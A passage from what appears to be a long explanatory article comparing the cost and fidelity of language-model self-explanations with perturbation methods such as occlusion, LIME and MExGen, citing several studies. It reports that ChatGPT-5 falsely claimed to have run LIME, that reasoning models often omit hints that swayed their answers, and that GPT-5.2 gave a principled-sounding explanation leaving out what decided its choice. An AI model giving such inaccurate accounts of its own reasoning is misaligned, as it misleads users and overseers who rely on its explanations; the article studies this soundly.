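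| Kernel SHAP, package default | 637,000 | $5.09 | $509,000 |
| LIME, package default | 1.5 million | $12.20 | $1.2 million |

Even $12 may be trivial for a single disputed decision, but it becomes prohibitive when every prediction needs an explanation. The LIME figures are in line with a published one. Liu, Yu and colleagues put the cost of 50 LIME explanations of GPT-4o, at 1,000 calls each, at more than $100, or over $2 apiece. The running example would cost only $0.76 at GPT-4o's prices, but their figure is for a longer prompt containing worked examples, and $2 corresponds to prompts of about 800 tokens. The explanations were meant to show which worked examples could be removed to save money on input tokens. Liu, Yu and colleagues point out that the explanations would cost more than the shorter prompt could save.

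Cheaper models lower all the figures in proportion. On OpenAI's discounted Flex tier, GPT-6 Luna costs $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.25 per million output tokens, so a LIME explanation with 1,000 calls costs 1.5 cents. The self-explanation is still about 1,000 times cheaper, but few people would care about the difference on one review.

Providers also offer discounts, and the two main ones favour perturbation. The first is for batch processing, where the customer accepts a delay and pays half price at both OpenAI (*GPT-6 Astra*) and Anthropic (*Pricing*). If a user needs the label at once but can wait until tomorrow for the reasons, occlusion can run overnight for 3.9 cents. A self-explanation comes in the same call as the label, so the user pays the same rate for both.

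The second discount is for caching. The provider stores the results of processing a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt starts with the same text. OpenAI charges $0.40 per million cached tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, a twentieth of the normal input price, and Anthropic charges $0.20 for Claude Fable 5.2, a fortieth.

Occlusion benefits because its copies have so much text in common. With the instructions at the front, the copy that lacks sentence 15 is identical to the original for its first 380 tokens. Averaged over all 20 copies, 290 of the 480 tokens match. At OpenAI's rates the sum is:

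5,800 cached tokens × 0.05 + 3,800 other tokens + 100 for the labels + 125 for storing the prompt ≈ 4,300 units

or about 3.5 cents, less than half the full price. Liu and colleagues reach nearly the same saving for the arithmetic, about half, and note that caching leaves the scores unchanged apart from rounding. LIME gains less. It removes sentences at random, so most copies differ from the original near the start of the review, and little beyond the 100 instruction tokens is reusable. Its cost falls from 305,000 units to about 210,000, or $1.68.

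The discounts can be combined, as Anthropic states, and in the best case occlusion then costs about 2,200 units, or 1.8 cents. An explanation longer than about 440 tokens would cost more at full price. In practice the saving is less certain, because a batch job may start after the cache has expired, and the cache has to be able to match a prompt up to any sentence. Providers have also usually required a minimum prompt length for caching, often around 1,000 tokens, so a 500-token prompt might get no caching discount.

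### Models that reason before every answer

The running example assumes that the model can answer with one token. Many current models write out reasoning before the answer, and the customer pays for it. Google Cloud charges the output price for "response and reasoning". Reasoning is always on in Claude Fable 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI lists five levels of reasoning effort for GPT-6 Astra, from low to max, and no setting that turns reasoning off.

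If the model writes R tokens of reasoning before each label, perturbation costs

N × (T × p_in + (R + ℓ) × p_out)

because every perturbed copy triggers the reasoning again. With a modest R of 200, the prediction itself rises from 505 units to 1,505, occlusion from 9,700 to 29,700 (24 cents) and LIME from 305,000 to 1.3 million ($10.44). The 60-token explanation still costs 300 units, so it is now about 99 times cheaper than occlusion instead of 32 times.

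The earlier result, that 2,000 tokens of reasoning cost as much as occlusion, holds only if the occlusion calls can skip the reasoning and return a bare label. If the model reasons at that length before every answer, occlusion costs about 210,000 units ($1.68) and LIME about 10.3 million ($82). Using the reasoning as an explanation then adds no cost, because the customer has already paid for it as part of the prediction. However, it may not be a good explanation, and not every provider shows it in full.

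A tester could save money by lowering the reasoning effort for the perturbed copies, but the scores would then measure how the model behaves at low effort, which may not be how it produced the original label.

### The experiment behind the cost argument

The claim that self-explanations can replace perturbation with much less computation comes largely from a study of ChatGPT by Huang and colleagues. They used only 100 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences with sentiment ratings, because the full set of experiments took around half an hour per sentence. ChatGPT explained each label by scoring the words, either before or after giving the label. In a second version of each order, it named only the most important words, about a fifth of the sentence, without scores.

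For comparison, they ran occlusion and LIME on the same model, reducing the number of LIME copies from the package's default to ten per token. The average of 183 copies took about 20 minutes, or 6.6 seconds per call, which suggests that the calls ran largely one after another. If OpenAI had let them send all 183 at once, the wait would have been closer to that of a single call.

Part of those 20 minutes also went on generating word scores that nobody used. To keep the model the same, Huang and colleagues had to send every perturbed sentence with the original instructions, which included the request for scores. When the label comes first, a tester can avoid this waste by stopping the output after the label. That isn't possible when the explanation comes first, because the model has to write the explanation before it gets to the label. In the running example, putting a 60-token explanation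 before the label raises the cost of checking that explanation by occlusion from 9,700 units to 15,700, and by LIME from 305,000 to 605,000.

Huang and colleagues found that no method was clearly best on fidelity. The table gives their results for comprehensiveness, where higher is better, and sufficiency, where lower is better.

| | Comprehensiveness, explanation first | Comprehensiveness, label first | Sufficiency, explanation first | Sufficiency, label first |
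|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Self-explanation | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The self-explanations match LIME here, which led Huang and colleagues to suggest them as a low-cost substitute. The self-explanations did worse in another of their tests, which removed only about the top fifth of the words. Removing the words LIME ranked highest lowered ChatGPT's confidence by 0.17 and 0.18 (for the two orders), while removing the words ChatGPT had scored highest lowered it by 0.11 in both cases.

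The methods also disagreed strongly about which words mattered, even though their fidelity scores were close. If LIME and ChatGPT choose different words and score about the same, either several explanations are equally good or the tests don't distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The second seems more likely, given the numbers ChatGPT produced.

ChatGPT used only a few round values for its scores. The sentences averaged 18.2 words, but the scores took only 2.72 different values per sentence when they came before the label and 5.69 when they came after. Huang and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards human-like answers, since no person would rate a word at 0.6423. When they put examples with finer scores in the prompt, ChatGPT tended to give a word such as "the" exactly the score it had in the example, and a copied score doesn't show how the model used the word.

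The confidences were just as coarse, which was a bigger problem because occlusion, LIME and all the fidelity tests depend on them. Deleting a single word left ChatGPT's stated confidence unchanged for 82.6 per cent of words when the explanation came first, and for 54.5 per cent when the label came first. One example begins "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever." Confidence that the review is positive starts at 0.90. It is still 0.80 after "ever", "greatest" and both hyphenated adjectives are deleted, and drops to 0.50 only when "One" is deleted too.

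Occlusion gives most words a score of zero on such a model, however many calls the tester makes. The finding that self-explanations perform as well as LIME is therefore weaker than it sounds, because both were judged by a measurement that barely changed. Removing the top-scored word flipped ChatGPT's label in only 7 to 18 per cent of cases, compared with about 25 per cent for RoBERTa, an older and smaller classifier whose probabilities change more gradually. The finding about the number of calls does not depend on these measurements and has held up. ChatGPT gave its explanation along with the label, whereas a LIME explanation took 183 more calls.

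### What explaining does to accuracy

Asking for an explanation can also change the prediction. ChatGPT labelled 92 per cent of the 100 sentences correctly when it gave no explanation, 88 per cent when it explained after the label and 85 per cent when it explained before. When the explanation was a list of top words instead of scores, it labelled 83 per cent correctly when it explained after the label and 80 per cent when it explained before. With so few sentences, part of these gaps may be chance, but all four versions with an explanation did worse than the one without.

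The order of the explanation and the label can affect accuracy, because the model generates the label partly from any explanation that comes before it. This often helps with mathematics problems, where the model can use its intermediate results. Huang and colleagues think it hurts in sentiment analysis because a list of word scores can't express how the words combine. In the coma review, for instance, the high score for "good" can push a model that relies on the list toward the wrong label.

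An explanation that comes after the label can't have this effect, yet accuracy fell by four points. If the drop is more than chance, the cause must be in the prompt. The instructions to score every word come before the review, so the model reads them before it answers.

Later experiments had more mixed results. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 300 texts from each of five datasets. The tasks ranged from spotting personal attacks in Wikipedia comments (WikiAttack) to judging health claims against medical studies (HealthFC). Each explanation was a set of quotations from the text. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

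| | GPT-4, no explanation | GPT-4, label first | GPT-4, explanation first | Gemini, no explanation | Gemini, label first | Gemini, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 89.3 | 89.7 | 86.1 | 89.2 | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| SciFact | 84.3 | 87.0 | 83.3 | 82.0 | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| WikiAttack | 77.7 | 79.0 | 74.3 | 70.3 | 72.8 | 69.0 |
| Evidence Inference | 80.9 | 87.0 | 88.8 | 76.7 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
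| HealthFC | 73.3 | 83.5 | 78.3 | 78.7 | 80.9 | 81.9 |

When the label came first, asking for quotations raised accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons, the opposite of the ChatGPT result. When the explanation came first, asking for quotations raised accuracy in five comparisons and lowered it in five. Elbakian and Carton conclude that the order mostly does not matter. However, they found significant differences for GPT-4 on three datasets and judge that explaining first has a slightly negative effect on that model.

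The worked examples in the prompt are a likely source of the gains in the label-first order. The quotations can't be the source, because the model writes them after the label. In the versions with explanations, the examples apparently included the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence, so the model had examples of relevant evidence before it chose a label. If the gains do come from these examples, they might raise accuracy even when the prompt doesn't ask for an explanation.

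One of the largest gains was on Evidence Inference, a set of long articles about medical treatments, where GPT-4 labelled 159 of 179 texts correctly, or 88.8 per cent. This figure leaves out another 121 texts for which the model returned no valid quotation. If those texts were harder, the figure overstates the model's accuracy. Such failures also cost money. If 40 per cent of answers are unusable and each attempt is equally likely to fail, a user who retries until one works will need about 1.7 calls per text.

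Other work suggests that the explanation's content adds little for a large model. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) gave classifiers both the text and explanations that language models had already written. Smaller models trained on such explanations always did better with them. Three large language models without such training usually did no better with the explanations than without them. On e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the explanations made the large models worse.

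Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) report the most recent measurement, for images, in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*. They gave four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4, a few labelled pictures and asked them to classify a new one. They used the same pictures with five versions of the prompt. The first required only a label. The next three required, in turn, an explanation in ordinary language, a list of visible features, and a set of if-then rules. The last required statements in description logic, a formal language for defining categories that a computer can check. Accuracy fell at every step, from 93.8 per cent with no explanation to 90.1 per cent with formal logic, a difference of about 15 mistakes in the 416 runs for each version.

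The drop is small, but the most demanding format is probably also among the longest, so the user pays for more output tokens and gets a worse label. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues also found that better explanations tended to accompany correct labels, but this may only mean that some pictures are easier to classify and describe.

In these experiments, the effect of explaining on accuracy depends on the explanation's format and the task. A long or unnatural format tends to hurt, quotations after the label seem harmless, and written reasoning helps on problems that need several steps. Whether the explanation comes before or after the label should matter less with models that always reason before they answer, because that reasoning can influence the label in either case. Anyone adding explanations to a working system can measure the effect by running a few hundred labelled examples with and without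 the request for an explanation. For 500 examples as long as the running example, the two runs together cost about $5 at the prices above.

Measuring the change in accuracy is worth the cost, because a small loss can cancel the saving. A 60-token explanation is 7.5 cents cheaper per review than occlusion. If accuracy drops by four points, as it did for ChatGPT in the label-first order, there is one extra mistake in every 25 reviews, and the explanations save $1.88 over those reviews. If a wrong label costs the user more than that, occlusion is cheaper. Against LIME with 1,000 calls, the threshold is about $61 per mistake.

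Asking for the explanation in a second call avoids the problem. The model first labels the review from a prompt that does not mention explanations, so the label is the same as it would have been without one. The user then asks for the reasons. The model has to read the prompt again, so the explanation costs about 820 units instead of 320, or roughly 0.7 cents. That is still about a twelfth of the price of occlusion.

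## How much fidelity the cheap explanation gives up

In the running example, a 60-token self-explanation adds about a thirtieth as much to the cost as occlusion and about a thousandth as much as LIME. Researchers who compared the two approaches directly have mostly found that a model's self-written scores match its behaviour less well than perturbation scores do. But the gap varies widely with the task and the test, and in one comparison of prose explanations, the models' own reasoning did better.

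### Matching database records

Teofili and colleagues ran the fullest comparison, on models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. They tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets. Seven are standard collections of products, beers and restaurants. The models may have seen those during training, so the researchers added three synthetic datasets: fictional books, fictional car parts, and a stress test called FakER, whose records have 105 text fields each.

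In a single call, each model gave its answer, a score for every field (or every word), and an edited pair of records meant to reverse the answer. Teofili and colleagues used three prompts. One asked only for these outputs, one also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one included ten worked examples with explanations. None of the prompts said how to calculate the scores, because the study was about what models produce by themselves rather than how well they follow a procedure.

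The post-hoc methods all need many calls to the model. Lemon is a version of LIME for pairs of records. Certa starts from a third record that gets the opposite answer. To explain why the model does not match a Nikon D850 listing with a D750 listing, for example, it finds a listing that the model does match with the D750 and copies its values into the D850 record until the answer flips. It repeats this with many such listings and scores each field by the share of flips in which that field's value had changed. Minun edits the text of one record towards the other and looks for the shortest edit that flips the answer.

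The table shows the area under the removal curve when the methods score whole fields, averaged over the ten datasets. A smaller area is better.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 4.6 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation, plain prompt | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Self-explanation, step-by-step reasoning | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Self-explanation, ten worked examples | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Lemon | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
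| Certa | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Worked examples made the prompt longer and improved the self-explanations, but their area was still about twice Lemon's and five or six times Certa's. When the methods scored single words, the averages were 0.13 to 0.29 for self-explanations and 0.03 to 0.09 for the post-hoc methods. Every method did worse on FakER, where Lemon's area reached 0.35 for ChatGPT-5.

The edited records gave a similar picture. Teofili and colleagues applied each edit and ran the model again. According to the text of the study, the models' own edits to whole fields reversed the answer in 63 to 81 per cent of cases, although the averages in its chart run from 71 to 83 per cent. The figure for the post-hoc methods, together with a hybrid called Ellmer, is 82 to 100 per cent. (The chart also has identical numbers for ChatGPT-5 and Llama on every dataset, which is probably a copying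 error.)

Self-explanations used the fewest tokens and post-hoc methods the most. Ellmer, which uses self-explanations to narrow the search, needed ten to a hundred times fewer tokens than the post-hoc methods. The post-hoc methods therefore used more than ten times as many tokens as self-explanations.

People often want an explanation because they suspect the model is wrong, and Claude's self-explanations did worst when its answers were wrong. The area under the removal curve was then larger than for correct answers, by 0.47 with the plain prompt, 0.48 with step-by-step reasoning, and only 0.09 with worked examples. The other two models and the post-hoc methods showed almost no difference. The Claude figures need some caution because an accuracy score computed only on wrong answers starts at zero, and the study includes no explanation of how this was handled.

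### Does the test favour removal?

Both measures favour the post-hoc methods. Lemon ranks fields by masking or replacing them, so, like occlusion, it has an advantage on a removal test. Certa keeps copying values from a record that gets the opposite answer. If it copies all of them, the two records become identical and the answer must flip by then, which is why its validity is perfect on every dataset.

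Minun is a fairer comparison than Certa because it only approximates the search for edits that flip the prediction. Its edits to whole fields worked in 84 to 91 per cent of cases. For ChatGPT-5, the best self-explanations scored 81 per cent and Minun 87, a gap of 6 points, compared with 19 between the self-explanations and Certa. Minun can still test its edits on the model before choosing one, which a model writing a single answer cannot do.

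We can't tell how much of the gap on the removal curve comes from the same advantage. The study lacks the kind of random ranking that DeYoung and colleagues used for comparison, so it is unclear how far an area of 0.15 or 0.32 is from what a random ranking would score.

This objection does not affect several of the findings. By the chart's averages, 17 to 29 per cent of the edits the models proposed failed to reverse the answer, and that result does not depend on a comparison with Certa or Minun. Validity is also a lenient test, because the study did not measure the size of the edits.

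The self-explanations were also very uneven, which a bias towards removal methods can't explain, since all of them were tested the same way. On restaurant listings, Llama's scores produced an area of 0.90 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.04 with worked examples. The model matches these listings perfectly when it sees every field, so 0.90 means it could lose the fields it had scored highest and still get nearly everything right. The 0.90 is an outlier, and without it the average for the step-by-step prompt would be 0.25 instead of 0.32. But a user who sees only one list of scores can't tell whether it is a good one.

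Teofili and colleagues also compared the field rankings that the three prompts produced for the same pair of records. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The averages were 0.61 to 0.66 for ChatGPT-5, 0.29 to 0.66 for Llama and 0.31 to 0.37 for Claude. A tau of 0.31 means that two rankings put any two fields in the same order about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences in how a model reaches its answer under each prompt. Running a post-hoc method under each prompt would show how much, but the study does not include that check.

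The explanations were also internally inconsistent. If the word scores were right, averaging them within each field should rank the fields roughly as the field scores do. For self-explanations, the correlation between the two rankings was close to zero, averaging 0.02 to 0.09. Certa's correlations were higher but still low, at 0.15 for ChatGPT-5, 0.21 for Llama and 0.35 for Claude. Part of the inconsistency must therefore come from comparing words with fields.

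ChatGPT-5 beat Certa on one measure of consistency. The fields changed in its counterfactuals accounted for 72 to 78 per cent of the total attribution score, compared with 49 per cent for Certa. This is weak evidence of fidelity, because the prompt has the model write the scores before the edited records. The model can therefore make the edits agree with the scores even if neither is accurate. ChatGPT-5 also did much worse than Certa on whether the changed fields were among the top-scored ones (32 to 37 per cent, compared with 76 per cent).

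In the preprint of the study, Teofili and colleagues report another experiment that the published version leaves out. After each explanation, they asked the model what procedure it had used, collecting 20 answers per model. Most of ChatGPT-5's answers said that it had run LIME, and quoted the formula for LIME's weights and its linear model. That can't be true, because LIME needs the model's output for many changed copies of the input, and the model had written a single answer. Several other ChatGPT-5 answers described the scores as "illustrative placeholders". Llama's answers named at least seven different procedures. Claude's answers consistently described a rule of thumb that gives positive scores to fields that differ between the records and negative scores to fields that agree, and stated that the model had not run LIME.

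Teofili and colleagues conclude that the models' inability to carry out a proper procedure is a root cause of the poor scores. The evidence for this is thin, because the models' descriptions of their methods are themselves self-explanations. Claude's modest account may be no more accurate than ChatGPT-5's grand one. But the experiment gives users a reason to ignore any claim that attribution scores come from LIME or SHAP when the explanation was written in one call.

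### Summaries, film reviews and news articles

The gap was smaller in a study of news summaries. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces MExGen, a set of perturbation methods for models that write text instead of choosing a label. A summary has no single confidence score, so MExGen needs another way to measure how much the output changes when part of the article is missing. It can use the probability that the model still assigns to its original summary. Where the provider does not reveal probabilities, MExGen scores how similar the new summary is to the old one.

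Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with self-explanations from DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, and the much smaller Granite 3.3 8B. They made the task easy for the models by numbering the parts of each article and asking only for a ranking. Then they removed the top-ranked parts, up to 20 per cent of the text, and measured how much the summary changed. Larger numbers in this table are better.

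| News collection, model | Measure of change | MExGen's version of LIME | Occlusion | Self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, Granite | probability | 18.9 | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| XSUM, Granite | similarity | 15.4 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| XSUM, DeepSeek | similarity | 12.7 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Granite | probability | 17.3 | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Granite | similarity | 11.9 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
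| CNN/Daily Mail, DeepSeek | similarity | 14.1 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

MExGen's version of LIME won every time, by a factor of about two when it could use probabilities and by 4 to 34 per cent when it could not. This test favours perturbation even more than the one for database records, because the perturbation methods computed their scores with the same measure of change that the test used. Even so, DeepSeek's own ranking (last row) did as well as occlusion, at a small fraction of the price. The study also tested MExGen on question answering, where it beat other perturbation methods on both models, but did not compare it with self-explanations there.

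Self-explanations did better still against post-hoc methods that use the network's internals. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2026) asked four open models to classify short film reviews and long news articles that might contain signs of forced labour. When a model answered correctly, they asked it to pick out the words that supported its answer. They then masked words and tracked the difference in probability between the right and wrong answers.

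Masking the words that the models had picked reduced this difference at least as fast as masking the words that human annotators had marked. Over the first 5 to 10 per cent of tokens, it also worked better than masking those chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces the output back through the network and divides it among the input tokens. In the news articles, that method often gave its highest scores to formatting, such as the special marker that opens every text. It also gave high scores to news agencies' names, dates and places, while the models picked phrases about working conditions and trafficking.

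This result is less favourable to self-explanations than it sounds, because it also relied on perturbation. The models picked words without ranking them, so Brandl and Eberle had to choose the order of masking. The probability dropped steeply when they searched for the order that lowered it fastest, which meant masking candidates and running the model again at every step. When they masked the same words in random order, the drop was much less pronounced.

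The post-hoc methods also had an easily avoidable handicap, because they scored the marker at the start of the text. The model may well need that marker to work properly, but it doesn't help a reader understand why an article was flagged. MExGen lets users exclude punctuation, prompt templates and similar text from scoring, and a comparison that did the same could have turned out differently. Both post-hoc methods in the study rely on gradients or a related calculation, so the study provides little evidence about how self-explanations compare with LIME or SHAP.

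These experiments and the database results suggest that models are better at naming a group of words that contains the important ones than at ranking the words within it. ChatGPT's use of only a handful of round values in Huang and colleagues' study fits this pattern. A user who needs only a few highlighted phrases may therefore lose less fidelity by relying on the explanation produced with the answer than one who needs scores.

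Human annotators, who had no access to the models, picked words that were nearly as faithful as those the models picked. A model may likewise find the evidence for an answer by reading the text, without any information about how it reached that answer.

### Explanations in prose

Researchers usually test prose explanations by simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps a reader predict the model's output. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) warns that people in such tests may predict the output from their own knowledge of the world and ignore the explanation. It also cites an experiment in which people found self-explanations very convincing, but how convincing the explanations were did not correlate with how well they supported predictions.

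In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues count only how much an explanation improves the reader's prediction over one made without it, to limit the effect of the reader's own knowledge. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most cases were descriptions of people from standard datasets, and the models had to judge things like whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon quit. In those datasets, each pair consisted of real records that differed in at most two features, which avoids the broken or impossible inputs that perturbation methods can produce.

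Explanations from all 18 models helped the five language models that served as readers. The readers improved by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11 to 37 per cent, which means the best explanations corrected about a third of the readers' mistakes. The gain rose with size among the Qwen 3 models, from 0.6 billion parameters upwards, but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models, so more capable models will not necessarily explain themselves better.

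Part of the remaining error would persist even with perfect explanations, because models sometimes answer the same question differently. Mayne and colleagues measured this effect by running two models repeatedly. A reader who always knew the most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were 36 and 35 per cent, so the explanations left out much that was predictable.

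Despite the average gain, between about 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one case, a car with failed brakes will kill four men if it goes straight on and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. The explanation was clear and principled, but it didn't mention the victims' sex, which seems to have decided the choice. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The gain was lowest on dilemmas like this one (6 per cent) and highest on diagnosing diabetes (43 per cent).

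The wider results don't support the idea, which the dilemma might suggest, that models hide the influence of sensitive characteristics. In the income prediction task, explanations were more likely to mislead when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the difficulty of describing how the relevant features combine.

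Their study doesn't include a perturbation method, so it can't show how much fidelity a user loses by choosing the explanation produced with the answer. Hong and Roth compare the two kinds of explanation on pairs of questions about the same passage. They used MExGen to find the sentence or token that most influenced each answer. The table shows the reader's gain in percentage points for exact predictions.

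| What the reader received | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before its answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Top sentence from perturbation | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Perturbation result combining sentence and token | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| The model's explanation after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Perturbation result rewritten in fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
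| Top token from perturbation | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A short explanation written after the answer takes the least computation, but here the top sentence from perturbation helped the reader three to five times as much. Reasoning written before the answer helped more than either, and it takes no extra computation with a model that always reasons first.

The comparison is not quite even, though, because the reader got a whole chain of reasoning but only a single sentence from perturbation. When Hong and Roth supplied the top three sentences instead of one, the average gain from perturbation rose from 13.8 to 16.9 points, compared with 21.5 for step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning can also give the reader facts about the passage. In one example, it includes the fact that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the reader then correctly predicts that the model will not give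 a founding date for that office.

The wording of the explanation mattered about as much as its source. When a language model rewrote the perturbation results as a smoother sentence, without adding anything, the average gain fell to about 2 points. Adding the top token to the top sentence also lowered the gain, even though it gave the reader more information. Results this sensitive to phrasing depend on the reader as well as the explanation. Hong and Roth therefore also trained a small model to imitate the original one, with or without its explanations. Only step-by-step reasoning helped consistently.

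### Influences that the explanation leaves out

An explanation can improve predictions on average and still omit something that decided a particular answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, and its written reasoning should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and other reasoning models more faithful?*, found that reasoning models mention such cues much more often than ordinary models do, but still omit many of them.

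These figures look far worse than the results on predicting behaviour, but Mayne and colleagues argue that the figures have limited use because such tests measure a weakness that is disappearing. The test works only on answers that a hint can change, and hints change newer models' answers less often, which leaves fewer cases to count. Mayne and colleagues also quote Anthropic's statement, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of whether the model's reasoning is faithful.

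That is a good reason not to treat 25 per cent as the general rate at which explanations are faithful, but the finding still matters. In ordinary cases, a sensible reader would expect the features that matter, so a model can name them without any information about how it produced its answer. Nobody would guess the influence of a hint from the question, so an explanation would be most valuable there, and the models usually left the hint out. The car dilemma shows that more recent models can leave out an influence even when no hint has been planted.

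The hint test is a perturbation experiment. The tester runs the model with and without the hint and checks whether the answer changes, which is occlusion with one extra call. Perturbation therefore detects the influence that most of the written explanations omit, but only if the tester scores the part of the prompt that contains the hint. In the running example, every copy keeps the same 100 tokens of instructions, so if a hint were hidden in them, occluding the 20 review sentences would also miss it.

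### Whether such text explains the model at all

Some researchers think it is a mistake to compare the two methods as explanations at all. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Advait Sarkar (2024) argues that a model asked for its reasons generates text the same way it generates any other text. That process has no step that retrieves how the network computed the earlier answer, so the text does not explain the mechanism, even if it happens to be right. He proposes calling it an "exoplanation" to signal that it comes from outside the process it seems to describe. Sarkar thinks such text can still help people think critically about an answer, but he warns that people who mistake it for an account of the model's workings may come to harm.

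Much of the evidence fits his argument. ChatGPT-5's answers described a LIME procedure that never took place, and people with no access to a model picked a set of words nearly as faithful as the model's. But perturbation also fails his demanding standard, since LIME fits a simple formula to a model's outputs and doesn't show how the network computes them. LIME's scores are useful because they help predict how the output changes when the input does. Mayne and colleagues judge self-explanations by whether they also help with such predictions, and reply that text which does must carry real information about the model's behaviour, whatever process produced it.

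The two positions lead to different expectations about explanations written by another model. If a self-explanation is only a plausible justification of the answer, an explanation from another model that gave the same answer should be just as helpful. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one that a strong model from a different family had written for the same answer.

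| Normalised gain, per cent | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. Some of the advantage may come from reasoning that the model wrote before its answer and the outsider never saw. But the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before they answer, also had an advantage, so unseen reasoning can't explain all of it. If Sarkar's argument is read as claiming that these texts contain nothing specific to the model, it is too strong.

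In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations written by a different model achieved between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain from self-explanations. In Hong and Roth's experiment, about three quarters of the benefit of Llama's reasoning remained when the reader used it to predict other models. A reader of a self-explanation therefore learns mostly how a competent model would approach the case, and only a little about the particular model that gave the answer. A user who wants only the general approach could get it from a different model, perhaps a cheaper one. Mayne and colleagues took their outside explainers from the three best models in each family, so they did not test how cheap that model could be.

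## Making perturbation cheaper

Plain occlusion repeats a lot of work because the model rereads the same opening sentences in almost every copy. Most of the sentences the tester removes also turn out not to matter. Liu and colleagues built AttriBoT in 2024 to avoid this repetition and to move much of the work to a smaller model. They tested it on questions about documents, mostly with answers written by Llama 3.1 70B.

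Like MExGen, AttriBoT can measure changes in the probability of a whole response. The score of sentence i is

log p(R | full prompt) − log p(R | prompt without sentence i)

where R is the response that the model originally wrote. The tester puts the same R after every shortened prompt and records its probability. Researchers call this leave-one-out attribution, but it is occlusion with a different measure of change.

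### Shortcuts for occlusion

HotpotQA, one of the test sets, averages 41 sentences and 1,249 tokens per question, split into 10 paragraphs. The worked example here rounds this to 40 sentences of 30 tokens each, in 10 paragraphs of four sentences. With n sentences of T tokens each, plain occlusion processes n × (n − 1) × T tokens, or 40 × 39 × 30 = 46,800 in this example.

Reusing stored computation, as in the caching described earlier, halves the token count to 23,400. This works because the model processes text from left to right, so removing a sentence doesn't change the results for the text before it. The measured speed-up was about 1.6 times, below the theoretical 2.

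Testing paragraphs before sentences saves more. The tester removes one paragraph at a time and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. These make up a shorter prompt, from which the tester then removes single sentences. If each paragraph has H sentences and the tester keeps a share β of the paragraphs, the speed-up is

(n − 1) / [ (n − H)/H + β(βn − 1) ]

Keeping two paragraphs out of ten gives a speed-up of 39 / (9 + 1.4) = 3.75. If the tester always keeps the same number of paragraphs, the speed-up approaches H as documents get longer.

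This shortcut assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97. The assumption fails when sentences provide overlapping evidence, as in the earlier two-sentence review. If both sentences are in one paragraph, the tester sees a high paragraph score but low sentence scores, which is a useful warning. If they are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs may score low and be excluded. Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicate passages before the test, since search systems often retrieve the same information twice.

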